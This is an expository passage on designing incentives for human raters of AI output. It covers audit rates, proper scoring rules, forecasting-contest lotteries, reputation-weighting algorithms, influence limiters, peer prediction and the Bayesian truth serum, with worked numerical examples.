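Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, work out how many audits are enough. The organiser checks each item with probability p. On checked items, the rater's pay depends on whether they match the expert, and on the rest it is a fixed amount. Careful work costs the rater effort worth c per item. Being careful and honest is then the best choice if

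$$p\ \ge\ \frac{c}{E[\text{audit pay}\mid\text{careful}]-E[\text{audit pay}\mid\text{no effort}]}$$

For example, suppose careful work costs a rater 10 cents of effort per item, and raters earn one dollar each time they match the expert on an audited item. Careful raters match the expert 80% of the time and guessers 50%, so careful raters earn 30 cents more per audited item on average. The organiser must therefore audit at least one item in three to make care worth the effort. If raters earn five dollars per match, one in fifteen is enough.

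No rater's pay depends on what other raters report, so each does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. This holds even if the expert sometimes makes mistakes, as long as careful work matches the expert's view more often than a lazy answer does. Gao and colleagues also show that replacing the fixed payment with a reward for agreeing with other raters does not reduce the number of audits needed, and may increase it. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) rates such agreement schemes by the share of tasks an organiser would have to audit to do equally well. The scale runs from 0 for a scheme no better than paying at random to 1 for one that matches checking every task.

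The formula requires more auditing if lazy raters can do better than guessing. If a chatbot matches the expert 78% of the time and a match pays one dollar, careful work earns a rater only 2 cents more per audited item than using the chatbot, so no audit rate can make up for 10 cents of effort. At five dollars per match, the organiser would have to audit every item. Gao and colleagues also assume that raters don't mind risk and that the organiser doesn't care how much it pays out, which is truer of course grades than of wages. A rater with an outside interest in the result would need higher stakes. Each audit also takes an expert's time, while hundreds of raters can answer the same gold question.

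### Scoring stated probabilities

A rater who says "80% likely to be accurate" gives more information than one who says "yes", but only if the number is honest. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a rater gets the best expected score by stating their true belief. Let q be the stated probability and let y be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if not. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the two best-known rules, written here as losses, so lower is better:

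$$\text{Quadratic (Brier) score}=(q-y)^2\qquad\qquad \text{Logarithmic score}=\begin{cases}-\ln q & \text{if } y=1\\ -\ln(1-q) & \text{if } y=0\end{cases}$$

A rater who believes that the probability is b expects a quadratic loss of

$$b(1-q)^2+(1-b)q^2$$
$$=(q-b)^2+b(1-b)$$

The rater controls only the first term of the second line, which is zero when q = b and positive otherwise. By contrast, the absolute error |q − y| has expected value b + q(1 − 2b), which is linear in q, so the best report is 1 if b is above one half and 0 if it is below.

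The table shows the expected losses of a rater who believes that a summary is 70% likely to be accurate:

| Stated probability | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the quadratic rule. If a rater calls something 99% likely and it proves false, the quadratic loss is 0.98 and the logarithmic loss is 4.6. At 99.99%, the quadratic loss barely changes, while the logarithmic loss doubles to 9.2. The forecasting website Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, and its *Scores FAQ* warns that giving 0% to the correct outcome scores minus infinity. A logarithmic rule makes sense if a confident error could hurt someone, but a single typing mistake can ruin a rater's record. Good Judgment Open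 uses the quadratic score, for which the loss never exceeds 1.

Both rules reward calibration (events that a rater calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time) and sharpness (the stated probabilities are close to 0 or 100%). Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe the aim as maximizing sharpness while staying calibrated. Suppose half of 100 pieces of AI-written code will need repair. A rater who gives every piece a 50% chance of needing repair is perfectly calibrated but useless, with an average quadratic loss of 0.25. A second rater sorts the code into two equal piles, says 80% for one and 20% for the other, and is right about both rates, for a loss of 0.16. A third makes the same piles but says 100% and 0%, for a loss of 0.20. The developer can correct the third rater's overconfidence by reading 100% as 80% and 0% as 20%, but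 no such correction would help with the first rater, who can't tell the pieces of code apart.

A proper rule guarantees honesty only if raters try to maximise their average score. A rater who dislikes risk may report an 80% belief as something closer to 50%, because this brings the two possible payments closer together. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* proposes a fix that works in theory, in which the rater receives a fixed prize if their loss is below a randomly drawn number. Raters then want the highest chance of winning the prize, whatever their attitude to risk.

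People don't necessarily respond as the theory predicts. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020) found that when this payment rule was explained clearly, more than 40% of reports were false and only 15% of participants were consistently truthful. The false reports tended towards the middle of the scale. Participants were most truthful when the researchers withheld the incentives' numerical details. The published version, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), adds that most people who chose directly among the payments on offer did not pick the one that was supposed to be best for them. A developer may therefore do better to tell raters that honesty pays than to show them the formula.

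### When only the top scorer wins

A proper score stops being proper if only the rater with the best score wins a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters who think an event is 80% and 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, so they think they have a 20% chance of winning. If they report 95% instead, they win whenever the event happens, which raises that chance to 80%, even though it also raises their expected quadratic loss from 0.16 to 0.18.

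The best forecaster in a competition may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 50%. Alice forecasts 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it doesn't.

Real contestants exploit this. The winner of a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results said he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The Good Judgment Project created a similar incentive by naming only its top scorers superforecasters. Contests can also discourage people from sharing what they know, as Sempere and Lawsen (2021) complained about Metaculus tournaments in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*.

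Metaculus has since adopted a simpler system, in which winnings are proportional to the square of a forecaster's total score. It switched partly because a single user had sometimes won over 90% of the prize money, according to *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores*. Squaring still rewards risk, because a guaranteed score of 10 has a square of 100, while a coin toss between 0 and 20 has the same average score but an average square of 200.

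Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without an element of chance can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Their repair is a lottery. Let Rᵢ be one minus forecaster i's quadratic loss, so that higher is better. With n forecasters, the chance that forecaster i wins is

$$f_i=\frac1n+\frac1n\left(R_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\right)$$

Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises if they score above the average of the others and falls if they score below it. The chances always add up to 1. Forecasters can't affect each other's scores, and each one's chance of winning rises linearly with their own score, so the report that maximises their expected score also maximises their chance of winning. In the example with two forecasters, the one who believes 80% expects to win 50.5% of the time by honestly reporting 80%, and 49.4% of the time by reporting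 95%.

Those two figures are close because the lottery depends mostly on luck. With one question and n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 wins at most 2% of the time. With many questions, the organiser can run one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honesty remains the best choice if forecasters see the questions as unrelated, and the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows.

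Frongillo and colleagues' guarantee for the lottery requires about 440,000 questions to pick someone close to the best of 100 forecasters with 95% confidence. "Close" means that the winner's average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's. If everyone were honest, simply picking the top scorer would give the same guarantee with about 1,500 questions. Both numbers are cautious upper limits, but the lottery does need far more questions in large contests. Frongillo and colleagues offer a compromise that tolerates slightly dishonest forecasts, and the number of questions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters.

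A developer who only wants honest probabilities can avoid the problem by paying each rater according to their own score, with no prize for coming first. The problem returns when scores set lasting weights, because those weights are shares of a fixed total.

### Outcomes that arrive later

Forecasting questions, such as whether a piece of code will need repair within three months, require neither gold questions nor experts, because the developer can wait for the outcome and then apply a proper scoring rule. Nobody can look up the answer beforehand, and the questions can be as hard as the work itself.

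The developer must wait longer when the raters are more similar. The rater who says 50% about every piece of code and the one who correctly says 80% or 20% have average losses that differ by 0.09, and after about 28 outcomes that difference is twice its standard error. If another rater sorts the code equally well but says 75% and 25%, their average loss differs from that of the 80% and 20% rater by only 0.0025, and the developer would need more than 1,000 outcomes to detect the difference as clearly. By then the raters may have improved, become careless or left.

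The outcomes may also be unrepresentative. A developer finds out whether code needs repair only if somebody uses it, so warnings about code that the company discards never count for or against the rater who gave them. Occasionally auditing discarded work would fill this gap. Raters may also be able to influence the outcome. A programmer who has predicted that a piece of code will need no repairs has a reason not to fix its bugs until the three months are up.

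## Reputations that rise and fall with a rater's record

When outcomes arrive one at a time, the developer can adjust raters' weights after each outcome instead of waiting until their records are long enough to compare. Each rater's weight then serves as a reputation that changes with their record.

### Multiplicative weights and regret

The standard way to do this is called multiplicative weights. Everyone starts with the same weight, and after each question the developer multiplies rater i's weight by a number that depends on the rater's loss:

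$$w_{i,t+1}=w_{i,t}\,(1-\eta\,\ell_{i,t})$$

Here ℓ is the loss on question t, between 0 and 1, and η is the step size, which controls how quickly reputations change. A rater's influence on the next question is their share of the total weight. A similar algorithm called Hedge multiplies each weight by e^(−ηℓ) instead.

In the five-rater panel, if each mistake counts as a loss of 1 and η is 0.1, each mistake reduces a rater's weight by a tenth. The 80% rater will typically have twice the weight of each 60% rater after about 33 questions, and four times after about 66. Between those points, the panel follows the optimal rule. After that, the 80% rater alone determines the panel's answers, and accuracy falls from 80.5% to 80%.

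The method overshoots because it aims to match the best single rater, not the best combination. The usual measure of success is regret, the total loss of the combined answers minus the total loss of whichever rater turns out to have done best:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{i,t}$$

*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) explains that multiplicative weights keep regret to the order of √(T ln K) for K raters and T questions, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. With 100 times as many questions, total regret grows only tenfold, so regret per question falls to a tenth. If regret instead grows in proportion to T, regret per question doesn't shrink, and the panel keeps doing worse on average than its best member.

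Low regret is of little use if even the best rater is inaccurate. Regret can also be negative, because an average of raters can be more accurate than any one of them. This happened in one of Freeman and colleagues' simulations, where the average of 50 raters was close to the true probability.

### Changing weights during preference training

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply multiplicative weights to preference training. In each round, N raters look at m pairs of answers and state the probability that the first answer in each pair is better. The developer takes the weighted average of these probabilities, trains the model on it with DPO, releases the model, and then learns from customers which answer in each pair really was better. If p̂ᵢⱼ is rater i's stated probability for pair j, and yⱼ is 1 or 0 depending on what the customers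 preferred, the new weight is

$$w_i^{t+1}=w_i^t\left(1-\alpha\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat p_{ij}-y_j)^2\right)$$

With a step size α of (2/3)√(2 ln N / T), Hao and Duan prove that regret after T rounds is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

For five raters and 100 rounds, this bound comes to 0.27 per round. A developer who answered 50% to everything would have a regret of at most 0.25 per round, so the guarantee is worthless after 100 rounds. The bound falls to 0.027 per round after 10,000 rounds, but that would take about 190 years with the roughly week-long rounds Hao and Duan have in mind. Actual regret can be far below the bound.

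They also prove that regret can grow linearly if the developer uses the plain mean or the median. Their proof constructs a case in which one rater is always right and the others keep the squared error of the mean or median at one half or more. The mean doesn't have this problem when raters are equally accurate, because its average squared error can't exceed theirs.

In this model, the median also stops being strategyproof, because raters want weight rather than a particular result, and all the weight goes to the rater whose answer is the median. If everyone else says 70%, a rater who gives a different answer gets no weight. Any number can therefore become the answer everyone gives, whatever they believe.

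The evidence comes from simulations. Hao and Duan took prompts from a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, but generated the raters' opinions and the correct answers at random. Average regret fell towards zero under their rule and stayed well above zero under the mean and the median. They measured weights and regret, not whether the trained model wrote better summaries. Real customers would also be harder to use as a source of truth, since most see only one answer to their question and can't say whether another would have been better.

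### Why a rater might still exaggerate

Hao and Duan claim that their rule makes honesty each rater's best choice. Their proof assumes that a rater wants to maximize the sum of their weight w over all rounds. Because w falls in proportion to the quadratic loss, a proper score, an honest report gives the highest expected w.

But a rater's weight w matters only relative to the other raters' weights. If every weight doubled, the combined answer would stay the same. Hao and Duan make the same point and add that all the weights shrink over time. A rater who wants influence should therefore care about their share of the total, which is w divided by a sum that also depends on the outcome.

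Freeman and colleagues had already given a counterexample to honesty under this kind of rule. Suppose there are three raters with equal weights and a step size of 0.5. Two of them say that an event has no chance of happening. The third believes the chance is 50% and reports p. If the event happens, the other two each lose half their weight, and if it doesn't, they lose nothing. The third rater's share of the total is then

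$$\frac{1-0.5(1-p)^2}{2-0.5(1-p)^2}\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad \frac{1-0.5p^2}{3-0.5p^2}\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

| Report | Share if the event happens | Share if it does not | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 46.67% | 30.43% | 38.55% |
| 53% | 47.08% | 30.06% | 38.57% |

The third rater's best report is about 53%. If the event happens, the other raters lose half their weight, so each unit of weight the third rater keeps is a larger share of the total. The third rater therefore benefits from doing a little better in that case and a little worse in the other.

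The gain here is tiny, but the incentive to exaggerate grows with the size of the panel. If 99 other raters say 0%, rather than two, the remaining rater's best report is about 66%. Smaller steps reduce the incentive. Hao and Duan's formula gives a step size of 0.2 for 100 raters and 100 rounds, which lowers the best report to about 55% if each round has one question. Their simulations used 50 questions per round, so one answer hardly affects anyone's weight, and the best report is barely above 50% as long as the rater sees the questions as unrelated. The claim of truthfulness is wrong for raters who want influence, but in the setting that Hao and Duan simulated, their lies would probably be too small to matter.

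### Betting weight on accuracy

Freeman and colleagues' repair, the Weighted-Score Update, treats weight as money. It builds on a betting scheme that the economist Nicolas Lambert and colleagues published in 2008. Before each question, every rater stakes a fraction η of their weight. Raters who do better than the weighted average then win weight from those who do worse. If πᵢ is rater i's share of the total weight, the rule is

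$$\pi_{i,t+1}=\pi_{i,t}\big(1-\eta(\ell_{i,t}-\bar\ell_t)\big),\qquad \bar\ell_t=\sum_j\pi_{j,t}\,\ell_{j,t}$$

The winnings and losses cancel out, so the shares always add up to 1 and the developer never has to divide by a total. This restores the incentive to report honestly, because a rater's new share falls linearly as their own loss rises, and they cannot control the other terms. With a proper score, the honest report minimizes a rater's expected loss and so maximizes their expected share. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) points out that any rule that is linear in this way has the same property.

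In the three-rater example, the honest report of 50% now gives an expected share of 36.11%, compared with 36.10% for a report of 53%. Honest reporting gives a rater the highest expected share whatever the other raters say, so the rule is strategyproof for raters who care only about their share on the next question.

The stake has to be only a fraction of a rater's reputation, because otherwise one bad answer could take away most of it. If five raters with equal shares stake everything, and one is completely wrong while the others are completely right, that rater's share drops from 20% to 4%. With a stake of one tenth, it drops to 18.4%.

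The regret guarantee follows from the fact that no share can exceed 1. The best rater starts with a share of 1/K, and this share grows whenever they do better than the weighted average. If the panel kept doing much worse than its best member, that member's share would eventually have to pass 100%. Working this out gives a regret of at most (ln K)/η + ηT, and choosing η = √(ln K / T) turns this into

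$$R_T\le 2\sqrt{T\ln K}$$

This is slightly better than Hao and Duan's bound, so the stronger promise of honesty costs nothing in the guarantee.

Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest in which the public gave probabilities for American football games. Over 15,000 people took part in each of two seasons, but only 302 in one season and 375 in the other forecast all 267 games. On random groups of these regulars, the Weighted-Score Update had almost exactly the same regret as ordinary multiplicative weights. Hedge did better than both, as expected from theory for the quadratic loss. However, every method received the same forecasts, which people had made for a public leaderboard. The test therefore shows that the rule does little harm when reports stay the same, but it could not measure whether the rule makes people more honest.

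Asking every rater every question is expensive, so a developer may prefer to ask one rater at a time, chosen at random according to the shares. The developer then doesn't learn how the others would have done. Freeman and colleagues' version for this case occasionally picks a rater regardless of weight, and it needs eight times as many questions to halve its guaranteed regret per question. Zimmert and Marinov showed that a small correction to the loss estimates reduces this to roughly four times as many, the same as for methods that aren't designed to encourage honesty.

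### Raters who plan ahead

A rater who expects to work for months may care more about their weight next month than their weight on the next question, and under the Weighted-Score Update such a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting. Freeman and colleagues prove this with an example of two raters who start with equal shares. The first believes that two events have probabilities of 70% and 60%, and the second reports 40% and 0%. The first rater expects to win weight on the second question, and can win the most if the shares are equal at that point. So they have a reason to move their first report towards the other rater's, which keeps the shares closer together.

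At a step size of 0.5, the best first report is about 69.4%, and it gains about four millionths of the total weight. Freeman and colleagues left open whether larger gains are possible in other cases. They also tried a method that reruns a lottery on every past question and follows whoever wins the most, much like the fix for forecasting contests. Under this method, honesty is the best plan for any future date. But they could not prove that regret stays low, and with many raters the method did worse on the football data than the Weighted-Score Update, which they recommend even for raters who plan ahead.

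Another approach is to tolerate small lies. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) describes a result by Frongillo and colleagues about the rule behind Hedge. Raters who plan ahead never gain by moving their reports more than some constant times 1/√T from their true beliefs, and regret stays at the usual order of √(T ln K). Sadeghi and Fazel study a developer who follows several raters at a time, adding random noise to each rater's total loss and picking the raters with the lowest totals. Lies stay small if the noise follows a Laplace distribution, but not if it follows a normal distribution.

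*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presented the first method that makes honest reporting exactly optimal for raters who plan ahead and also has provably low regret. Before each new question, the method picks a rater at random for every earlier question and gives them a penalty point with probability ½ + ℓ/4, where ℓ is their loss on that question. The developer then follows the rater with the fewest points. An honest report minimises the chance of a point because that chance is linear in the loss, and redrawing all the points before each question prevents raters from planning around earlier luck.

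The randomness raises regret to order √(TK) log T because each past question counts against at most one rater. Ignoring constants and the log T factor, a panel of 100 raters would need about 22 times as many questions as under ordinary multiplicative weights to reach the same regret per question. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that most of this increase is unavoidable.

The proof also assumes that each rater sees the questions as independent, in both their outcomes and the other raters' reports, and that all beliefs are fixed before the first question. It therefore does not cover raters who learn as they go. Ratings of one AI system are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions. If a model tends to invent quotations, a sensible rater who finds one will expect more in later answers.

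### Building a record and spending it

All of these results assume that the rater wants weight for its own sake, so they don't cover a rater who builds up weight to influence a single decision.

For example, suppose ten raters start with equal weights under ordinary multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1. One of them secretly works for a company and is more accurate than the rest, with a loss of 0.10 on every question compared with their 0.20. After 300 questions, this rater holds 70% of the weight, and the effective number of raters has fallen from ten to two. Question 301 asks whether the company's product is safe. The other nine put the probability at 10%, the company's rater puts it at 100%, and the weighted average is 73%. The product turns out to be unsafe, so the company's rater loses a tenth of their weight, but they still hold 68% of the total after the weights are rescaled.

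Reputations of this kind also fall slowly when nobody is cheating. If the same rater became careless after question 300 and started losing 0.25 per question, their weight would take nearly 600 more questions to return to the level of the others. A larger step size would make reputations fall faster, but they would also rise faster.

A low-regret guarantee does not prevent the lie, because it counts every question equally and the lie adds at most 1 to the panel's total loss, a normal amount over 300 questions. The Weighted-Score Update does not prevent it either. It makes honesty the best way to gain weight but does not restrict how a rater uses that weight.

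### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami's 2008 letter, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, mentions a side market for this kind of influence, in which companies could pay users of the news site Digg to rate their articles highly. The letter summarises the influence limiter, an algorithm Resnick and Sami had introduced a year earlier, which requires raters to earn the influence they would need to do damage.

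The algorithm processes ratings in sequence, and each one moves the current prediction. Once the truth is known, the algorithm calculates how much each move reduced or increased the error. A rater's balance is a small starting allowance of c/n plus the net reduction in error from their moves so far. The algorithm limits each move so that it can't do harm greater than the rater's balance. An attacker with up to n fake accounts can therefore do net damage of at most c, even if there are no honest raters.

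Suppose n is 100 and c is 1, so 100 fake accounts can together do no more net damage than one completely wrong forecast. Each account starts with a balance of 0.01. One way to enforce the limit is to move the prediction toward an account's forecast by a fraction of the distance equal to the account's balance. If the prediction stands at 50% and a newcomer says 90%, it moves only to 50.4%. If the newcomer is right, the squared error falls by 0.004 and the balance rises by the same amount, to 0.014. If the newcomer keeps getting similar questions right, they reach full influence after 15 answers.

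During that time the system mostly ignores good advice. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most of order log(n/c), so when c is 1, preparing for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 only doubles the bound. They also prove that any system with the same protection must lose about as much in the worst case, because telling an informed newcomer from a lucky guesser takes many ratings. Therefore, no useful system can withstand unlimited fake accounts, since it would have to ignore everybody.

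With the limiter, a rater who repeats the current prediction gains no reputation, which discourages copying. But an honest expert who arrives after the prediction is already right also gains none.

An attacker can still build a balance on routine questions and use it on an important one. The limit applies to the damage an attacker does minus the good they have already done, and it also counts all questions equally. A rater with a balance of 1 can push one prediction completely to the wrong answer. A developer who knows in advance which questions matter most could count errors on them at, say, fifty times the normal rate, so that an attacker would first have to do fifty times as much good. Resnick and Sami also warn that the algorithm measures only the immediate effect of each rating, so an attacker who can predict how the system will use a rating later may do harm that never shows up in their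 balance.

*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) provides a later guarantee under very pessimistic assumptions. Its protocol is for a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent member, and a user's worst-case loss doesn't depend on how many users there are. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes. It is therefore better suited to a system that can give each group different advice than to a developer who has to train one model for everyone.

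### When reputations stop rising

Simpler reputation rules are easier to explain to raters and to audit, but they can lose most of the benefit of weighting. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested a rule from a working system that sorts receipt items into categories for price statistics. Each rater starts with a weight of 1. After every item, the weight rises by 0.1 if the rater agreed with the weighted majority and falls by 0.1 if not, within limits of 0 and 2. The system's operators chose the rule because they needed a single auditable score per rater.

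The real data are confidential, so Beskorovainyi simulated 12 raters judging 1,500 items. Five experts were right 85 to 97% of the time, five mediocre raters 58 to 72%, and two adversaries 35 to 50%. With three votes per item, the weighted vote recovered the true labels no better than a simple majority, and with seven votes it was about two percentage points better. The Dawid-Skene method beat the majority by six to seven points throughout.

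The cap is the main cause. A rater who agrees with the majority 65% of the time gains 0.03 per item on average and reaches the maximum after about 33 items. An expert reaches it sooner, but both then have a weight of 2. Log-odds weights would give a 90% rater about three and a half times the weight of a 65% rater. In the simulation, the median expert and the median mediocre rater both finished at 2.0. With three votes per item, the adversaries finished at 1.9, probably because each adversary's own vote was one of the three that determined the majority.

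Beskorovainyi also trained classifiers on the resulting labels and tested them on clean data. The table gives F₁ scores for the most accurate type of classifier. F₁ combines the share of correct items the classifier found with the share of its finds that were correct. With perfect training labels, the classifier scored 0.997.

| Votes per item | Majority | Additive weights | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
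| 3 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.988 |
| 7 | 0.979 | 0.986 | 0.992 |

For a cruder classifier, the choice of method made a difference of less than 0.01. The simulation also favours Dawid-Skene because the simulated raters made mistakes independently, as that method assumes. Beskorovainyi concludes that the additive rule is defensible for auditing but not for accuracy, and suggests that developers should at least use log-odds weights instead.

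The rule also scores raters against the majority instead of a known outcome, so even without the cap it would penalise the specialist in the example of the 100 medical answers for being right about drug interactions.

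## Scoring answers to a single question when the truth is unknown

Rewarding agreement also gives raters a reason to hide unusual opinions. The simplest scheme of this kind, output agreement, rewards two raters if they give the same answer. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a computer game in which two strangers labelled the same picture and scored when their labels matched. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx. Few partners will know the species, so the player is more likely to score by typing "lynx".

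The problem also affects questions with only two possible answers. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good. Raters like 85% of the good answers and 45% of the bad ones, and they form their impressions independently. A rater who dislikes an answer thinks it has only a 21% chance of being good. But even bad answers please many people, so the rater still expects a 54% chance that the next rater will like it. If raters are rewarded only for agreeing, this rater should claim to like it too.

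### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed the peer-prediction method, which scores raters when the truth is unknown. Each rater reports only an impression. The organiser uses it to forecast another rater's report, then scores that forecast against the actual report with a proper scoring rule.

The chatbot example uses their numbers. A rater who likes an answer should estimate a 71% chance that another rater will like it, and a rater who dislikes it should estimate 54%. The organiser therefore treats the reports "like" and "dislike" as forecasts of 71% and 54%. The table uses the logarithmic rule and adds two dollars to every score, which keeps the payments positive without changing anyone's incentives.

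| Rater's report | Pay if the other rater reports "like" | Pay if the other rater reports "dislike" |
|---|---|---|
| Like | $1.66 | $0.76 |
| Dislike | $1.38 | $1.23 |

If the other rater is honest, a rater who dislikes the answer expects $1.31 for saying so and $1.24 for lying, while a rater who likes it expects $1.40 for saying so and $1.33 for lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no rater can gain by changing only their own report. The method is incentive-compatible, but it is not strategyproof, because a rater's best report depends on what the other rater does.

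The rewards for effort are small. A rater who reports "like" without reading anything expects $1.34, and one who reads carefully and reports honestly expects $1.37. If the effort of reading is worth ten cents to the rater, the organiser has to multiply the payments by more than four. Miller and colleagues show that large enough payments can always make up for the effort, and that larger payments can also overcome a conflict of interest. But if a rater disliked an answer and would gain a dollar by praising it, the payments would have to be about 15 times those in the table to make honest reporting worthwhile.

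### When everyone gives the same answer

Suppose instead that all raters report "like" every time. Each earns $1.66, and anyone who switches to "dislike" earns only $1.38, so this is also an equilibrium. It pays 29 cents more than honesty and requires no reading. Researchers call it an uninformative equilibrium because the reports contain no information about the chatbot. Everyone reporting "dislike" is another one, though it pays only $1.23.

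Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that honesty is typically not the best-paying equilibrium of a peer prediction method. It never is when there are two possible reports and each rater is compared with only one other. In that case, matching the other rater's report always pays more than not matching it. Honest raters sometimes disagree, so they earn less on average than raters who all give whichever answer pays more when matched.

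Miller and colleagues suggest charging each rater for someone else's payment, so that the total is always zero and the raters can't all gain together. This removes the 29-cent advantage, but honest raters also earn nothing on average, even though they still have to read the answers.

### What the organiser has to know

The organiser must know what raters believe about the share of good answers, and about how often people like good and bad ones, to calculate these payments. Miller and colleagues propose estimating these beliefs from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction with Private Beliefs*, object that this is circular, because past ratings are a good guide only if people rated honestly without the method, in which case the organiser doesn't need it.

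They propose asking each rater for a forecast before and after seeing the item. In their example, a customer thinks there is a 59% chance that another buyer will like a camera, tries the camera, and lowers the forecast to 34%. The organiser infers that the customer disliked it, and uses that opinion to score another buyer's forecasts. A developer could do the same with AI output by asking raters for a forecast before showing them the model's answer, but each rater would have to make two forecasts per item. The method works only when there are two possible opinions, such as like and dislike.

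Raters may also know something about their colleagues that the organiser's formula leaves out. In the earlier example of 100 medical answers, the specialist recognises a falsehood about drug interactions that fools the other four raters. If the specialist knows that the others will like the answer, the specialist earns $1.66 for going along with them and $1.38 for honesty, according to the table. Miller and colleagues concede that no scoring rule can separate a rater's own opinion from what the rater knows about other people's. They compare the problem to employees telling their boss what he or she wants to hear.

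Real impressions are also finer than "like" and "dislike". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models raters who form an impression on a continuous scale and report "like" if it is above some threshold. Most of the equilibria in several well-known methods then disappear, and some of those that remain are unstable, so a small shift in raters' thresholds can grow. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) points out that the usual guarantees assume raters value each extra point equally, which is not true if they receive a bonus for passing a cutoff. The paper's method keeps honesty optimal for any rater who prefers higher scores, but this is proved only for two possible impressions.

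### The Bayesian truth serum

In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, each rater gives an answer and forecasts how many others will give each answer. The method rewards accurate forecasts, and answers that turn out to be more common than raters forecast. The organiser doesn't need to know raters' beliefs in advance.

Let x̄_k be the share of raters who give answer k, and ȳ_k the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of that share. In a large group, a rater who gives answer a and forecasts a share of y_k for each answer k scores

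$$\ln\frac{\bar x_a}{\bar y_a}+\sum_k\bar x_k\ln\frac{y_k}{\bar x_k}$$

The sum is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. The first term rewards answers that are more common than raters forecast, which encourages honesty because people treat their own impression as evidence about other people's. In the chatbot example, raters who like an answer forecast that 71% of raters will like it, and those who dislike it forecast 54%. If the answer is bad, 55% of raters dislike it, but the average forecast for "dislike" is only 37%. The first term is then 0.38 for "dislike" and −0.30 for "like". If the answer is good, the first term is −0.73 for "dislike" and 0.22 for "like". A rater who dislikes the answer thinks it is 79% likely to be bad, and so expects a first term of 0.15 for answering honestly and −0.19 for lying.

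Prelec's proof assumes that all raters start with the same beliefs (a common prior) and differ only in what they observe. Two raters who give the same answer should then make the same forecast. As Lehmann notes, the forecasts make this easy to check, but no study has reported doing so, and public datasets suggest that people's starting beliefs often differ greatly.

Uninformative equilibria also remain a problem. The two parts of the score cancel out across a large group, so honest raters score zero on average. Raters can also score about zero without reading anything if they all give the same answer and forecast near-unanimity.

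The method can reward lying in small groups. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three raters in which someone with a high opinion of an item expects a score of −0.45 for reporting that opinion and 0.30 for claiming a low one. The formula for small groups adds an imaginary answer of each kind so that no share is zero. With so few real answers, this makes the less common opinion look more popular than it is.

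Their robust version works for any group of at least three, provided that there are only two possible answers and the raters share a common prior. To score rater i, the organiser takes another rater's forecast y_j of the share who will say yes and moves it up if rater i said yes, or down if rater i said no:

$$y'=y_j\pm\min(y_j,\,1-y_j)$$

The organiser then scores both y′ and rater i's own forecast against a third rater's answer, using a quadratic rule with a maximum score of 1, and adds the two scores. In the chatbot example, a rater who dislikes an answer expects the adjusted forecast to score 0.66 if they report this truthfully and 0.54 if they lie.

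The robust version still has an uninformative equilibrium. If everyone reports "like" and forecasts that 100% will do the same, they all earn the maximum total of 2, compared with an average of 1.47 for honest raters.

### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

An organiser can also use the same two questions to choose an answer, whatever the raters earn. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose the surprisingly popular rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than people forecast.

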